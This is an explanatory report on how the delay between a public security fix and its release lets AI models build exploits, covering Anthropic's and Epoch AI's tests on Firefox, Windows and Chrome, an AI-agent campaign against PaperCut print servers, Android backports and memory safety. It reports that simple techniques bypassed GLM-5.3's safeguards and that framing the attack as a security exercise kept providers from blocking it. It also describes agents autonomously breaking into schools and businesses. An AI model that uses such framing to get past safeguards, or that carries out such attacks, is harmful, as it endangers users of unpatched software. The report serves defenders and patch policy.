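Suppose the photo library uses the width written inside an image without checking it. The fix adds a line that rejects any width too large for the memory set aside. Anyone who reads that line can tell that older versions accept such images, and roughly what a harmful one would contain. Before the fix, an attacker had to search the whole library for a mistake that nobody had noticed in nine years.

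Developers often add a regression test with the fix to check that the bug doesn't come back in later versions. The test usually includes an input that triggers the bug, so it can serve as a ready-made proof of concept.

Large projects publish fixes before releasing them because many people work on the same code and need each other's latest changes, and because testing takes time. In Chrome, fixes added to the main code typically take weeks to reach the version most people use, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google copies serious security fixes into the current version sooner, but these are also public as soon as they enter the main code.

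KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements, so an attacker has to pick them out from the other changes. This used to take enough skill and time to protect most users. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack on Windows computers in 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network equipment, took about two weeks. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit and the other nine took less, so waiting several weeks was never entirely safe.

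### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates in the background, and users only have to restart it. Even so, the 18 fixes they studied were public for a median of 19 days before release. All of them were in the engine that runs websites' JavaScript, a common first target in attacks on browsers.

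Each model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld internet access and the regression test. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old copy but not the new one. An exploit had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript programs can't normally reach.

Claude Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and 13 of its 14 within 40 minutes. Its first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, produced 11 proofs of concept but only two exploits. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. Each model had 50 attempts at each of the 18 fixes, and Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept on every attempt for seven of them, compared with one for Opus 4.8.

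If an attacker needs 12 hours to build an exploit, a 19-day release lag leaves even users who update immediately exposed for 18.5 days. However, the test left out two parts of a real attack. It ran the engine alone. In the full browser, these exploits would be confined to the restricted process in which Firefox runs websites, and the attacker would need a second flaw to get out. The researchers also told the model which change to study, so it didn't have to find the security fixes. The reported times come from the fastest of three attempts at each step, and the researchers had turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. On the other hand, a real attacker could sometimes have read the regression tests.

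The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026. Each could give an attacker full control of a computer, but only if the attacker could already run programs on it. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled files before and after each update, automatic reconstructions of the code, and Microsoft's short public descriptions. Within six hours, Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash Windows, at a total cost of about $2,200. It then built full exploits for eight of them, for $15,700 in total. No other model built one. The slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* reports that all eight took 18 hours.

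Some organisations use Microsoft's exploitability ratings to decide which patches can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those and a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers can do.

### Epoch AI's attack on the whole browser

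Few attackers could get access to Mythos Preview, but Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to attack the whole Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on that version's release day, and told it to look for fixes that were public but not yet in the released browser. The model chose which flaws to use and worked without further help. An attack succeeded if opening a web page was enough to send a file from the user's computer to the attacker.

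GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions tested, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. The team framed the task as a security exercise, and none of the companies providing the model blocked it.

This fills both gaps in Anthropic's Firefox test, since the model found the security fixes itself and attacked the complete browser. But the six successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the versions were three major releases and a small update to each, so their code was mostly the same. Every successful attack on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which the model found again in each attempt. Without it, the flaw revealed by the public fix gave the attacker only limited control of the browser. Epoch AI reported the extra flaw to Mozilla, and Firefox 159 fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues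 expect this fix to make similar attacks harder, but hadn't tested whether they still worked.

The $1,000 also excludes startup costs. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early tests and a realistic offline environment for the experiment. A real attacker wouldn't need the offline environment, but would probably have to pay for some failed attempts. Even an attacker who spent $100,000 once and then attacked a new version every week for a year would pay an average of about $3,000 per version.

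The six versions were current for a total of 40 days. If an attacker had started work each time a version came out and taken the full 48 hours, people who installed every update immediately would still have been exposed for 28 of those days. At 12 hours per version, they would have been exposed for 37. They had no newer version to install, so only a shorter release lag or keeping the fixes private for longer would have helped them.

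### What does the failure on Chrome show?

The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 in computing. The team succeeded against Firefox with a similar total budget, also over $100,000, which is some evidence that Chrome was the harder target for GLM-5.3 with these instructions. The results don't show that Chrome is at least 100 times harder to attack, because the $1,000 for a Firefox version is only part of the Firefox total.

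The experiment doesn't show that Chrome is safer in general, and KIberblick notes that Epoch AI's researchers rejected that reading. One extra flaw was decisive in the most recent Firefox attacks, and finding a comparable flaw in Chrome could have reversed the result. The experiment also can't separate the possible causes. Chrome may have had fewer useful fixes waiting for release at the time, its internal barriers may be stronger, or the team's instructions may have suited Firefox better.

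The result may not last long either. The failure is weak evidence of what the strongest closed models could do to Chrome in October 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, the delay given in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, attackers could download a model comparable to those by about May 2027. Ament and colleagues also mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model due in early November. Early benchmark results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

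### More fixes give attackers more to read

Release lag becomes more dangerous as defenders find more bugs. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. Firefox 159 contained 167 security fixes (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025.

An attacker who reads the public code needs only one or two fixes that lead to a working exploit. If each fix independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the attacker has a 22% chance of getting at least one exploit from 25 fixes and an 81% chance from 167. The 1% is an invented figure and much lower than the success rate in Anthropic's test, which covered only one part of the browser.

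Mozilla has found signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes to exploit bugs that stronger models found, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026). Until users have the update, a defender's stronger model then helps an attacker who has only the weaker one. Mozilla and Google are releasing fixes faster to shorten that period.

### How much do faster releases help?

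If a project releases an update every $T$ days and fixes become ready at random times, a fix waits an average of $T/2$ days for the next release. Adding $q$ days of testing makes the average release lag

$$q + \frac{T}{2}$$

Chrome's history fits this well. Spadafora reports in *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches* that the median wait from public fix to release fell from 33 days in Chrome 76 to 15 days in Chrome 78, after Google began releasing updates every two weeks. BetaNews reports in *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security* (2023) that the later move from two weeks to one was expected to deliver fixes 3.5 days sooner on average, exactly the difference the formula gives.

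How much this reduces exposure depends on the attacker. The table assumes three days of testing and a user who installs each update as soon as it comes out:

| Time between releases | Average release lag | Average exposure if an exploit takes 3 weeks | If it takes 2 days | If it takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 17 days | 1.8 days | 15 days | 16.5 days |
| 2 weeks | 10 days | 0 days | 8 days | 9.5 days |
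| 1 week | 6.5 days | 0 days | 4.5 days | 6 days |
| Half a week | 4.75 days | 0 days | 2.75 days | 4.25 days |

When attackers needed three weeks to develop an exploit, moving from monthly to weekly releases reduced the average user's exposure by less than two days. Against an attacker who needs two days, the same change reduces it by 10.5 days. Releasing even more often helps less, because testing makes up a growing share of the remaining wait. Moving from weekly to twice-weekly releases reduces exposure by 1.75 days, slightly less than cutting testing from three days to one.

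Chrome began releasing a major version every two weeks in September 2026, starting with Chrome 153 (Lilly, 2026, *Google Doubles Chrome Update Velocity With New 2-Week Patch Schedule*). Google already shipped weekly security updates between major versions and was testing two a week. Firefox also switched to a two-week cycle that month, with weekly updates. Epoch AI's attacks succeeded after these changes, so weekly releases alone weren't fast enough to prevent them.

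Google says triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days in total, but this looks like the best case. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists four Critical flaws among the 247 security fixes in Chrome 155, released on 6 October. People had reported the four flaws 6, 8, 25 and 83 days earlier. The dates don't show when each fix became public, so for the most recently reported flaw, the wait between public fix and release was six days at most and may have been much shorter.

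Mozilla also plans to change which fixes it publishes together. Taking over Firefox normally requires one flaw to run code in the process that displays a web page and another to escape that process. If fixes for the two kinds of flaw are never waiting for release at the same time, an attacker can learn only half of the attack from public code. The plan could work well for people who update promptly, but someone a week or two behind could still be missing both fixes. GLM-5.3 also found the second half of its recent attacks without using a public fix. Mozilla hasn't given a start date, and doesn't want the new system to delay fixes.

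A project can also keep a fix out of the public code until just before release, as curl does for serious flaws. If the fix is public for only 48 hours before the release, an attacker who needs 48 hours to build an exploit from it has no time to use it before the release. An attacker who needs 12 hours has 36 hours to use it, instead of several days or weeks.

### Monthly patches on Windows

Microsoft releases most Windows security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Outsiders can't read a fix until they can compare the updated files with the old ones, so the release lag is zero by the definition used here. But a fix that just misses one release is delayed four or five weeks until the next, which leaves users exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently. Microsoft releases fixes for the most critical flaws, and for those under active attack, outside this schedule.

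| Software | When outsiders can first read a fix | Regular security updates | How users get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | In public code, before release | Weekly | Downloads in the background, takes effect on restart |
| Chrome | In public code, before release | Weekly, with twice a week on trial | Downloads in the background, takes effect on restart |
| Windows | On release day, from compiled files | Monthly, with urgent fixes sooner | Spread over several days in many organisations, usually with a restart |

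After Microsoft releases a Windows update, the danger comes from the delay in installing it. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, as an example of fairly fast patching. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's computers, and forces a restart on day 11.

Suppose an attacker has an exploit one day after the release, which is slower than SecurityWeek's figure of 18 hours for all eight. A computer that gets the update and restarts on day 7 is exposed for six days, and one whose user puts off restarting until day 11 is exposed for ten. If the exploit took a month, as it did for most of the flaws in Mandiant's analysis, neither would be exposed. The Autopatch schedule was therefore reasonable when Microsoft could expect attackers to take weeks.

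Restarts delay browser updates too. Google says waiting for users to restart Chrome can account for a significant part of the risk, compared with the time it takes to prepare the fix. Since version 150, Chrome on Mac has restarted itself when an update is ready and no windows are open. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of a running browser one at a time, which would make most restarts unnecessary. Microsoft already offers some Windows fixes that don't need a restart.

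### What do faster updates cost?

Security teams often test patches because an update can break something that used to work. Axios points out that many fixes also require downtime. Mozilla says its browser needs several days of testing before a release. When it announced the two-week cycle, some users complained that Firefox would break things twice as often, according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026). Mozilla called the new schedule an experiment and said it would watch for problems.

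More frequent releases don't necessarily mean more faults. Doubling the number of releases for the same amount of work puts about half as many changes in each, which should make a fault easier to trace. The bigger risk is cutting the testing time for each change, or sending an update to everyone at once. Chrome 155 was due to reach users over "days/weeks". A gradual rollout lets a company stop a bad update before most people have it, but the last people to receive the update stay exposed for longer.

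Businesses that hold updates back for their own tests face the same trade-off. Suppose a delay of $d$ days has a probability $p$ of catching a fault that would have cost $F$. Let $h$ be the daily chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaws, and $B$ the cost of one. When $h$ is small, the delay is worthwhile only if

$$p\,F > d\,h\,B$$

For example, a week's delay for testing might have a 1 in 50 chance of preventing a $20,000 failure, which makes it worth $400. If a break-in would cost $1 million, the delay is worthwhile only if the daily chance of a break-in, $h$, is below 1 in 17,500. When exploits took a month to develop, $h$ was close to zero for the first week, so testing added almost no security risk. An attacker with an exploit on the first day can push $h$ above that limit, though most businesses have no good way to estimate $h$.

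Google's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* recommends automatic updates for everyone. It suggests that businesses look for problems early by testing their most important tasks, or by having a group of employees use the Beta version, which comes out before the main release. Most of the testing then happens before the release, so it doesn't delay the update for other employees. For changes likely to break websites, Google also lets businesses keep the old behaviour for several versions, so they can install the security fixes while they adapt. Google offers an Extended Stable version of Chrome for organisations that still need to check every change before installing it.

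## What happens to copies, old versions and devices downstream?

Chrome and Firefox users get fixes directly from the company that wrote the browser. Most other software reaches people through somebody else, who has to notice a fix upstream, work out whether it applies, and ship it again. The fix is usually public while they do this, so attackers can use it to work out the vulnerability and exploit it until the update ships.

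### The routes a fix can take

Suppose the photo library's maintainers have just released their fix. The library runs in many places that they don't control, and different people have to act in each:

| Where the library runs | How the fix arrives | Who has to act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop with a current Linux distribution | A new package | The packagers, then the user | The user puts off the update |
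| A university server on a distribution that changes little for years | A backport to the library's 2021 version | The packagers, then the administrator | Nobody notices the fix, or it doesn't fit the old code |
| A photo editor whose developers copied the library's code | A new version of the editor | The editor's developers, then the user | The developers have forgotten about the copy |
| A phone | New firmware, the built-in software that runs the device | The operating system's maker, the phone's manufacturer, then the user | The fix waits at each company, or one of them leaves it out |
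| A school's own photo server | A manual upgrade | The school's administrator | The administrator has no time, or fears breaking something |

A shared package is the easiest case, because one update repairs every program that uses it. Copied code is harder to fix, because Ana can install the fixed package and still have the old flaw in her photo editor if the editor contains its own copy of the code. Nappa and colleagues found this problem among some of the Windows users they studied.

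Developers may also not know what their software contains. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) discusses a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Sixty percent of the organisations and projects surveyed said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their code. Teams reviewed the dependencies of those components only about half the time.

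### Late fixes and lost fixes

When a fix passes through several organisations, their delays add up. If organisation $i$ tests for $q_i$ days and releases every $T_i$ days, the average total wait is

$$\sum_i \left(q_i + \frac{T_i}{2}\right)$$

With invented but plausible figures for the phone:

| Organisation | Testing | Time between releases | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photo library | 3 days | 14 days | 10 days |
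| The operating system's maker | 14 days | 30 days | 29 days |
| The phone's manufacturer | 21 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| Total | | | 105 days |

The library's maintainers can do little about most of the wait for a fix. Moving to weekly releases would get it to phone owners 3.5 days sooner, while they would get it 30 days sooner if the manufacturer moved from quarterly to monthly releases.

Companies downstream can miss some security fixes altogether, as well as ship others late. If the operating system's maker and the phone's manufacturer each pick up 95% of the fixes they should, about ten in every 100 never reach the phone. More frequent releases don't help with these, because nobody has queued them for release.

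### How Android phones missed a fix for 19 months

Google's kernel fuzzer, syzbot, found a memory error in 2017 in Binder, the part of Android that programs use to pass messages to each other. An attacker who could already run code on a phone could use it to take full control. Stone (2019), who investigated the case for Project Zero, gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | syzbot reports the bug to public mailing lists, with a short program that triggers it |
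| February 2018 | Developers fix it in Linux 4.14 and in three older kernels that Android maintains |
| Late summer 2019 | Google receives information that an attacker has an exploit for it |
| 26 September 2019 | Project Zero tells the Android team that the bug is a security problem |
| 3 October 2019 | Project Zero publishes the flaw |
| 7 October 2019 | The first updates reach affected Pixel phones |

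Linux developers patched the bug about three months after syzbot reported it. Owners of the first two generations of Google's Pixel phones waited another 19 months or more, because Google did not list the fix in Android's monthly security bulletin, which phone makers rely on to choose fixes for phones they have already sold. Neither syzbot's report nor the Linux patch had mentioned security, and the bug had no CVE record until 2019. The Pixel 3, which went on sale in October 2018, already had the fix.

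Even a single company can fail to pass a fix from one of its teams to another. Google ran the fuzzer, maintained Android and sold the Pixel phones, but nearly all of the delay came from the Android team not knowing that the bug was a vulnerability. Once the team learned this, it sent updates to other phone makers within 24 hours and to Pixel owners within 11 days.

The evidence that attackers used the flaw is good but indirect. Google's information suggested that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, had an exploit for it that was part of an attack installing the company's Pegasus spyware. Project Zero never obtained a copy of the exploit, but thought it highly likely that somebody was using it against people, and gave Android seven days to respond instead of the usual 90.

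It is also unclear whether the public fix helped the attackers. Stone (2020), in *CVE-2019-2215*, considers it equally possible that they found the bug before syzbot did or found it later by searching syzbot's reports for fixes missing from Android's bulletins. The attackers' description of the exploit correctly listed the Pixel 3 as unaffected, so they probably wrote the description after that phone went on sale, but they could already have had the exploit for years. If they had it before November 2017, syzbot's report led to a fix that protected everyone who bought a newer phone. If they learned of the flaw from syzbot, the report and the fix endangered owners of older phones.

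Stone found the flaw by searching for a lost fix in the Binder code rather than the whole kernel. She compared the Pixel 2 and Pixel 3 versions, which differed by about 25 changes. She had the description of the exploit to guide her, but her first guess was a different bug.

The February 2018 fix also introduced a second memory error. The fuzzer found this error too, and developers fixed it upstream in the same month, but the second fix didn't reach phones already on sale either. A manufacturer that copied only the first fix would have replaced one flaw with another. Stone recommends that developers label each fix with the earlier change it repairs, so that people downstream know to take both. She also recommends that Android regularly take all recent fixes from the upstream kernel, so that nobody has to identify the security fixes one by one.

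Another Binder flaw shows a delay at the same point. The French security company Synacktiv (2020) notes that the kernel fix became public on 6 November 2018 and the CVE record on 1 March 2019. The flaw gave full control of Android versions dating back to late 2014, and attackers could study the fix during those 115 days. Manufacturers who waited for a CVE record had no reason to hurry in that time.

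The Linux kernel project now issues CVE records for its own bugs, so a fix like the one for Binder is less likely to go unlabelled. But it issues so many records that manufacturers must sort through a much longer list.

### Can AI find and write the missing backports?

In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca. Nisimi searches public projects for vulnerabilities that the maintainers fixed in the main code but not in the version people download. Bressers says these missing fixes used to be very hard to search for and are now very easy. Nisimi scans public code continuously and says he has found thousands of them.

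Maintainers usually know that the bug is a vulnerability, unlike in the Binder case. The public change often includes the number of a security advisory, so outsiders can easily spot the gap. Nisimi says the problem is that backporting is manual, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have a label that is supposed to trigger an automatic backport, but people forget to apply it or the automation fails. Small teams generally prefer to spend their time on new features.

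It's hard to know how many of the thousands put users in danger. Some fixes may be waiting for the next scheduled release, and some older versions may never have contained the flaw. Nisimi's employer also sells security products. But even a small fraction of thousands would give attackers many flaws to exploit, and they can run the same search.

Defenders can close a gap once they find it by backporting the fix, and AI may be more reliable at this than at writing new fixes. The developer starts from a correct fix, finds the matching code in the older version, then adapts the change and tests it. Functions in the older version may have different names or be in different files. All the kernel backports submitted from PortGPT were accepted, which is consistent with AI being reliable at this task, although people may have chosen which ones to submit. The second Binder flaw shows one way a backport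 can go wrong, since a tool that copies a single fix perfectly can still miss a later change that corrects it.

Who maintains an old version determines whether easier backporting helps more than easier searching. A distribution with paid packagers can scan its supported versions every day and start backporting each missing fix as soon as the gap appears. If nobody supports a version, only attackers have much reason to search it.

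### How long do people take to install a fix?

Nappa and colleagues' figures for patching half of the Windows machines, 27 days with silent updates and 41 with manual ones, give a rough idea of how many are still vulnerable when attacks start. Suppose that the same share of the remaining machines updates each day. If half have updated after $h$ days, the share still vulnerable after $t$ days is

$$2^{-t/h}$$

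| Days after release | Still vulnerable, silent updates | Still vulnerable, user has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 90% | 93% |
| 30 | 46% | 60% |
| 90 | 10% | 22% |

When exploits took a month, silent updates at this speed protected about 14 more machines in every 100 before attacks could start, but they protect only about three more against an attacker who is ready in four days. They still shorten everyone else's exposure, but an update has to arrive within days to protect most people before attacks start. WordPress's forced update came closer to that speed. If its first-day pace had continued, only about 6% of the vulnerable organisations would still have been vulnerable after four days.

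Real updating has a longer tail than the formula predicts, because some people never install updates. The slowest machines may also be in well-funded organisations. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Kotzias and colleagues that a patch for software on enterprise computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. Under the formula, patches would have reached 90% of the Windows machines in 90 days with silent updates and 136 days without. The two studies cover different programs and years, so comparing them can't show that businesses are slower than other users. The Windows data are also more than a decade old, and browsers, at least, now update much faster.

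In the Linux Foundation's 2026 survey, the most common reason for putting off a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). Most practitioners (83%) were concerned about the work that frequent component updates create, and only 44% felt prepared for it. Teams with a person or group dedicated to AI-related threats were more likely to fix most new alerts right away (43% compared with 23%), though they probably have more money and staff in general. Abby Kearns, who runs ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors, argues in her article for OpenSSF that more scanning won't help an organisation much if its backlog consists of fixes it is afraid to install.

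### 395 organisations and a print server

PaperCut NG and MF are programs that schools, businesses and other organisations run on their own servers to manage printing. On Thursday 27 August 2026, their maker warned that attackers were already using an unknown flaw in them. According to PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), the first emergency patch came out at 2:10 on Friday morning, Australian time, a second that evening and a third on Tuesday 1 September. A fully tested version followed on 10 September.

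A separate attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began work on Monday 31 August. *Agents Gone Wild*, a report by the security company GreyNoise, describes the campaign from the company's own monitoring of the attacker. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents running on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's tool that lets a model write and run code. The agents built exploits for two PaperCut flaws, tested them on a practice network, and broke into a real organisation less than four hours after starting from nothing. Once the full campaign began, they compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

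The agents broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of the servers, which probably reflects who buys PaperCut. The attacker collected login credentials from 280 servers but had taken over the whole Windows network at only 12 organisations when GreyNoise last looked. At one American high school, the takeover came seven minutes after the first break-in. According to GreyNoise in SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, nearly all the tasks ran without human help, though a person appears to have interrupted a handful of times.

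Several features of the product made this possible:

- Many PaperCut servers accepted connections from the whole internet, so the attacker could find them with a commercial scanning service and reach them directly.
- On Windows, PaperCut runs by default with the highest level of access to the machine, and the machine usually belongs to the organisation's main network. A flaw in a print program could therefore expose much more than printing.
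- Owners had to download and install each patch themselves.
- The early patches broke some customers' logins, and a rarely used feature for looking up ID cards stopped working until an administrator changed a setting.
- The emergency versions had the same version number as the unpatched ones, so the warning inside the program stayed on even after an owner had patched it.

Other features belonged to the customers. Those on version 23 or earlier had no patch and had to upgrade first. Some had expired licences, and PaperCut offered them temporary ones so that they could upgrade. Administrators had about three days, including a weekend, to patch before the AI campaign began. Some victims had also left two Windows flaws from 2021 unpatched, which gave the agents one of their ways to take over a network.

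Even administrators who patched promptly may not have been safe. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026) listed versions older than the second emergency patch as affected. In a later advisory, PaperCut names the third patch, released on 1 September after the campaign had started, as the fix for both flaws, and says it blocked further kinds of attack that were already under way. GreyNoise doesn't say which versions the victims were running, so we can't tell how many had installed an earlier patch. The Canadian notice also notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 31 August. An organisation that waits for this list before treating a patch as urgent would have had no head start on the campaign.

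PaperCut told customers to block access from the internet immediately, which would have protected them whatever version they ran. In at least one case, a Cloudflare filter kept the agents out.

AI's contribution is easy to overstate. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* notes that several groups, including ransomware gangs, widely exploited an earlier PaperCut flaw in 2023, so this kind of server was already an attractive target. Once a working exploit existed, an ordinary script could also have broken into the 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The more important change is that one attacker, with an AI model and little human work, went from a public warning to a tested exploit and a first victim in an afternoon.

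Another AI-run campaign did much worse against software with safer settings. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the AI tried more than 460 targets and broke into none of them autonomously. The attacker compromised the three confirmed victims by hand. Two of the autonomous attempts failed because the software required a login. Unit 42, the research team that investigated, thought the attacks had narrowly failed and would have succeeded against weaker default settings.

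### Devices that will never get the fix

Suppose a digital picture frame uses the photo library too. Its maker may have closed down, or may have built it with no way to install updates. Many internet-connected devices and much of the equipment in factories and power systems are in a similar position. Some run on hardware that the upstream project no longer supports. Others could be updated, but updating would be expensive and might stop a machine that has to keep running.

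Fixing the library can make the frame's owner worse off, because the public fix shows attackers where the flaw is and the frame will stay vulnerable until somebody throws it away. One researcher argued in 2026 that this will make the next year or two difficult even if AI eventually favours defenders, because each old flaw that defenders fix can then be used against everyone who doesn't update. Cheap exploits make this worse. An expert would rarely have spent weeks attacking a picture frame, but an AI agent might attack thousands for a few dollars each.

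The main objection to keeping quiet is that it protects the frame only until an attacker finds the flaw independently. The Binder attackers may well have done so before any public report existed, and AI makes independent discovery more likely for every program. Maintainers also can't fix the library for phones and laptops without revealing the flaw in the frame. Leaving it unfixed would keep everyone who could have updated exposed too.

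Publishing a flaw can also help people who have no patch. PaperCut customers on version 23 could follow the advice to block outside connections because PaperCut had told them about the problem. A hospital or factory with security staff can do the same for an old machine, or move it to a separate network. This helps much less at home, where the owner of a picture frame probably doesn't know that it contains the photo library and won't read an advisory about it. The objection is right for those owners, unless an attacker would have found the flaw soon anyway. The manufacturer could have spared them most of the risk by supporting the frame for as long as people were likely to use it, or by designing it to refuse connections and images from strangers.

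## How much does memory safety change the outcome?

The picture frame's owner would not have needed an update if the photo library had never contained the bug. About two-thirds of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard describe memory errors, which C and C++ allow and languages such as Rust, Java and Python mostly prevent. A project's language therefore affects how many bugs there are to find, what an attacker can do with them, and how easily a machine can confirm them.

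### What a memory error looks like

Suppose the photo library sets aside room for a row of four pixels, then copies in as many as the image asks for:

```c
char row[4];
for (int i = 0; i < width; i++)
    row[i] = image[i];
```

The loop works for an image with a width of 4. If a damaged image gives its width as 6, the loop writes two bytes past the end of the row and overwrites whatever the program keeps there. That might be another pixel or a value that determines which code runs next. Whoever made the image chooses the extra bytes, because they come from the image.

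This is an out-of-bounds write. The other common memory errors are:

- **Out-of-bounds read:** the program copies data from beyond the row and may reveal a password or key. Heartbleed was one of these.
- **Use-after-free:** the program gives back a piece of memory but goes on using it after something else has moved in.
- **Uninitialised memory:** the program reads a piece of memory before putting anything there, and gets leftovers.

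In Rust, the same loop would stop the program at the fifth pixel. Rust's compiler also rejects code that could use memory before it is initialized or after it is freed, while Java and Python keep memory for as long as anything refers to it. The missing width check is still a bug, but now a damaged image only makes the photo app close. A crash like that can still be a vulnerability on a server that many people depend on.

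### Who gains when a program has fewer memory errors?

Having fewer bugs to find helps defenders, however good each side's tools are. In the model of 100 bugs, attackers alone know of $N \cdot p \cdot (1-p)$ bugs, so halving $N$ halves their zero-days. Maintainers also have fewer reports to triage, and attackers have fewer public fixes to study.

Defenders also gain from having fewer bugs that give attackers full control of a program. An attacker who can write to memory can often make a program run any instructions they choose, whatever the program was for. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) describes memory errors as generally more severe than other vulnerabilities, more often remotely reachable and more likely to be exploited. There are many exceptions. The logic errors on Anthropic's dashboard were rated high or critical more often than the memory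 errors.

It's less clear who gains when fewer bugs cause a crash. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, treats memory errors as the class that AI finds most easily, because a model can check its guess "at almost no cost". *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning* lists the real flaws that AI scanning found in one project, and 15 of the 17 were out-of-bounds or use-after-free errors. Without a crash to look for, both sides have to work out what the programmer intended. If each side independently finds 90% of 20 bugs, attackers alone hold about two. If the bugs are harder and each side finds only half, attackers alone hold five. Maintainers also have to spend more time judging reports that come without a crash, but they know better than an attacker what the program is supposed to do.

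To combine these effects, suppose a library has 70 memory errors and 30 logic errors, and anyone who searches finds 90% of the memory errors and 30% of the logic errors:

| Who searches | Memory errors attackers alone hold | Logic errors attackers alone hold | Share a safe language would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and defenders | 6.3 | 6.3 | 50% |
| Attackers only | 63 | 9 | 88% |

When attackers and defenders both search for vulnerabilities, defenders find most of the memory errors anyway, so a memory-safe language removes only half of the vulnerabilities attackers would otherwise have. It helps much more when a project's maintainers have no time to search, but they are also unlikely to have time to change languages.

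### Android's record since 2019

Around 2019, Google's Android team began moving new code to memory-safe languages. The Hacker News (2025) gives the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities that year as 223. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. Dividing by the percentages Google published gives a rough count of everything else:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 223 | 36 |
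| Share of all Android vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |
| Other vulnerabilities, implied | about 70 | about 114 |

Memory errors' share of Android vulnerabilities fell partly because other vulnerabilities increased, but memory errors themselves fell by 84% and total vulnerabilities roughly halved. The increase in other vulnerabilities also makes it unlikely that researchers had simply lost interest in Android. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences against AI-driven vulnerability research and rated it strong only for memory-safe languages.

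### Is Rust really a thousand times safer?

Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's 5 million or so lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++, so he puts the reduction at more than 1,000-fold.

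One bug is a tiny sample, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the Rust figure is about 1.1 per million lines, still some 900 times lower. The comparison has bigger problems:

- People have had much longer to find bugs in the C and C++ code. If they have found only one in 20 of the Rust bugs so far, the true density is 4 per million lines, and the reduction is 250-fold.
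- Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google counted the 1,000, which looks high. In Shi and colleagues' data, Firefox contained about 46 vulnerabilities per million lines at a given time. The two measures differ, but using 46 would make the reduction 230-fold.
- Google's engineers chose which parts of Android to write in Rust, and those parts may have been easier to get right.

With the first two corrections applied together, Rust is still about 12 times safer, which is a large advantage. This estimate is deliberately low, and the true figure is probably much higher because the compiler blocks most of these errors before the code can run.

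Rust also seems to save developers work. Medium and large Rust changes needed rolling back about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Google compared changes of similar size written by overlapping groups of its own developers, so differences in skill probably don't explain the gaps, though differences in the tasks might.

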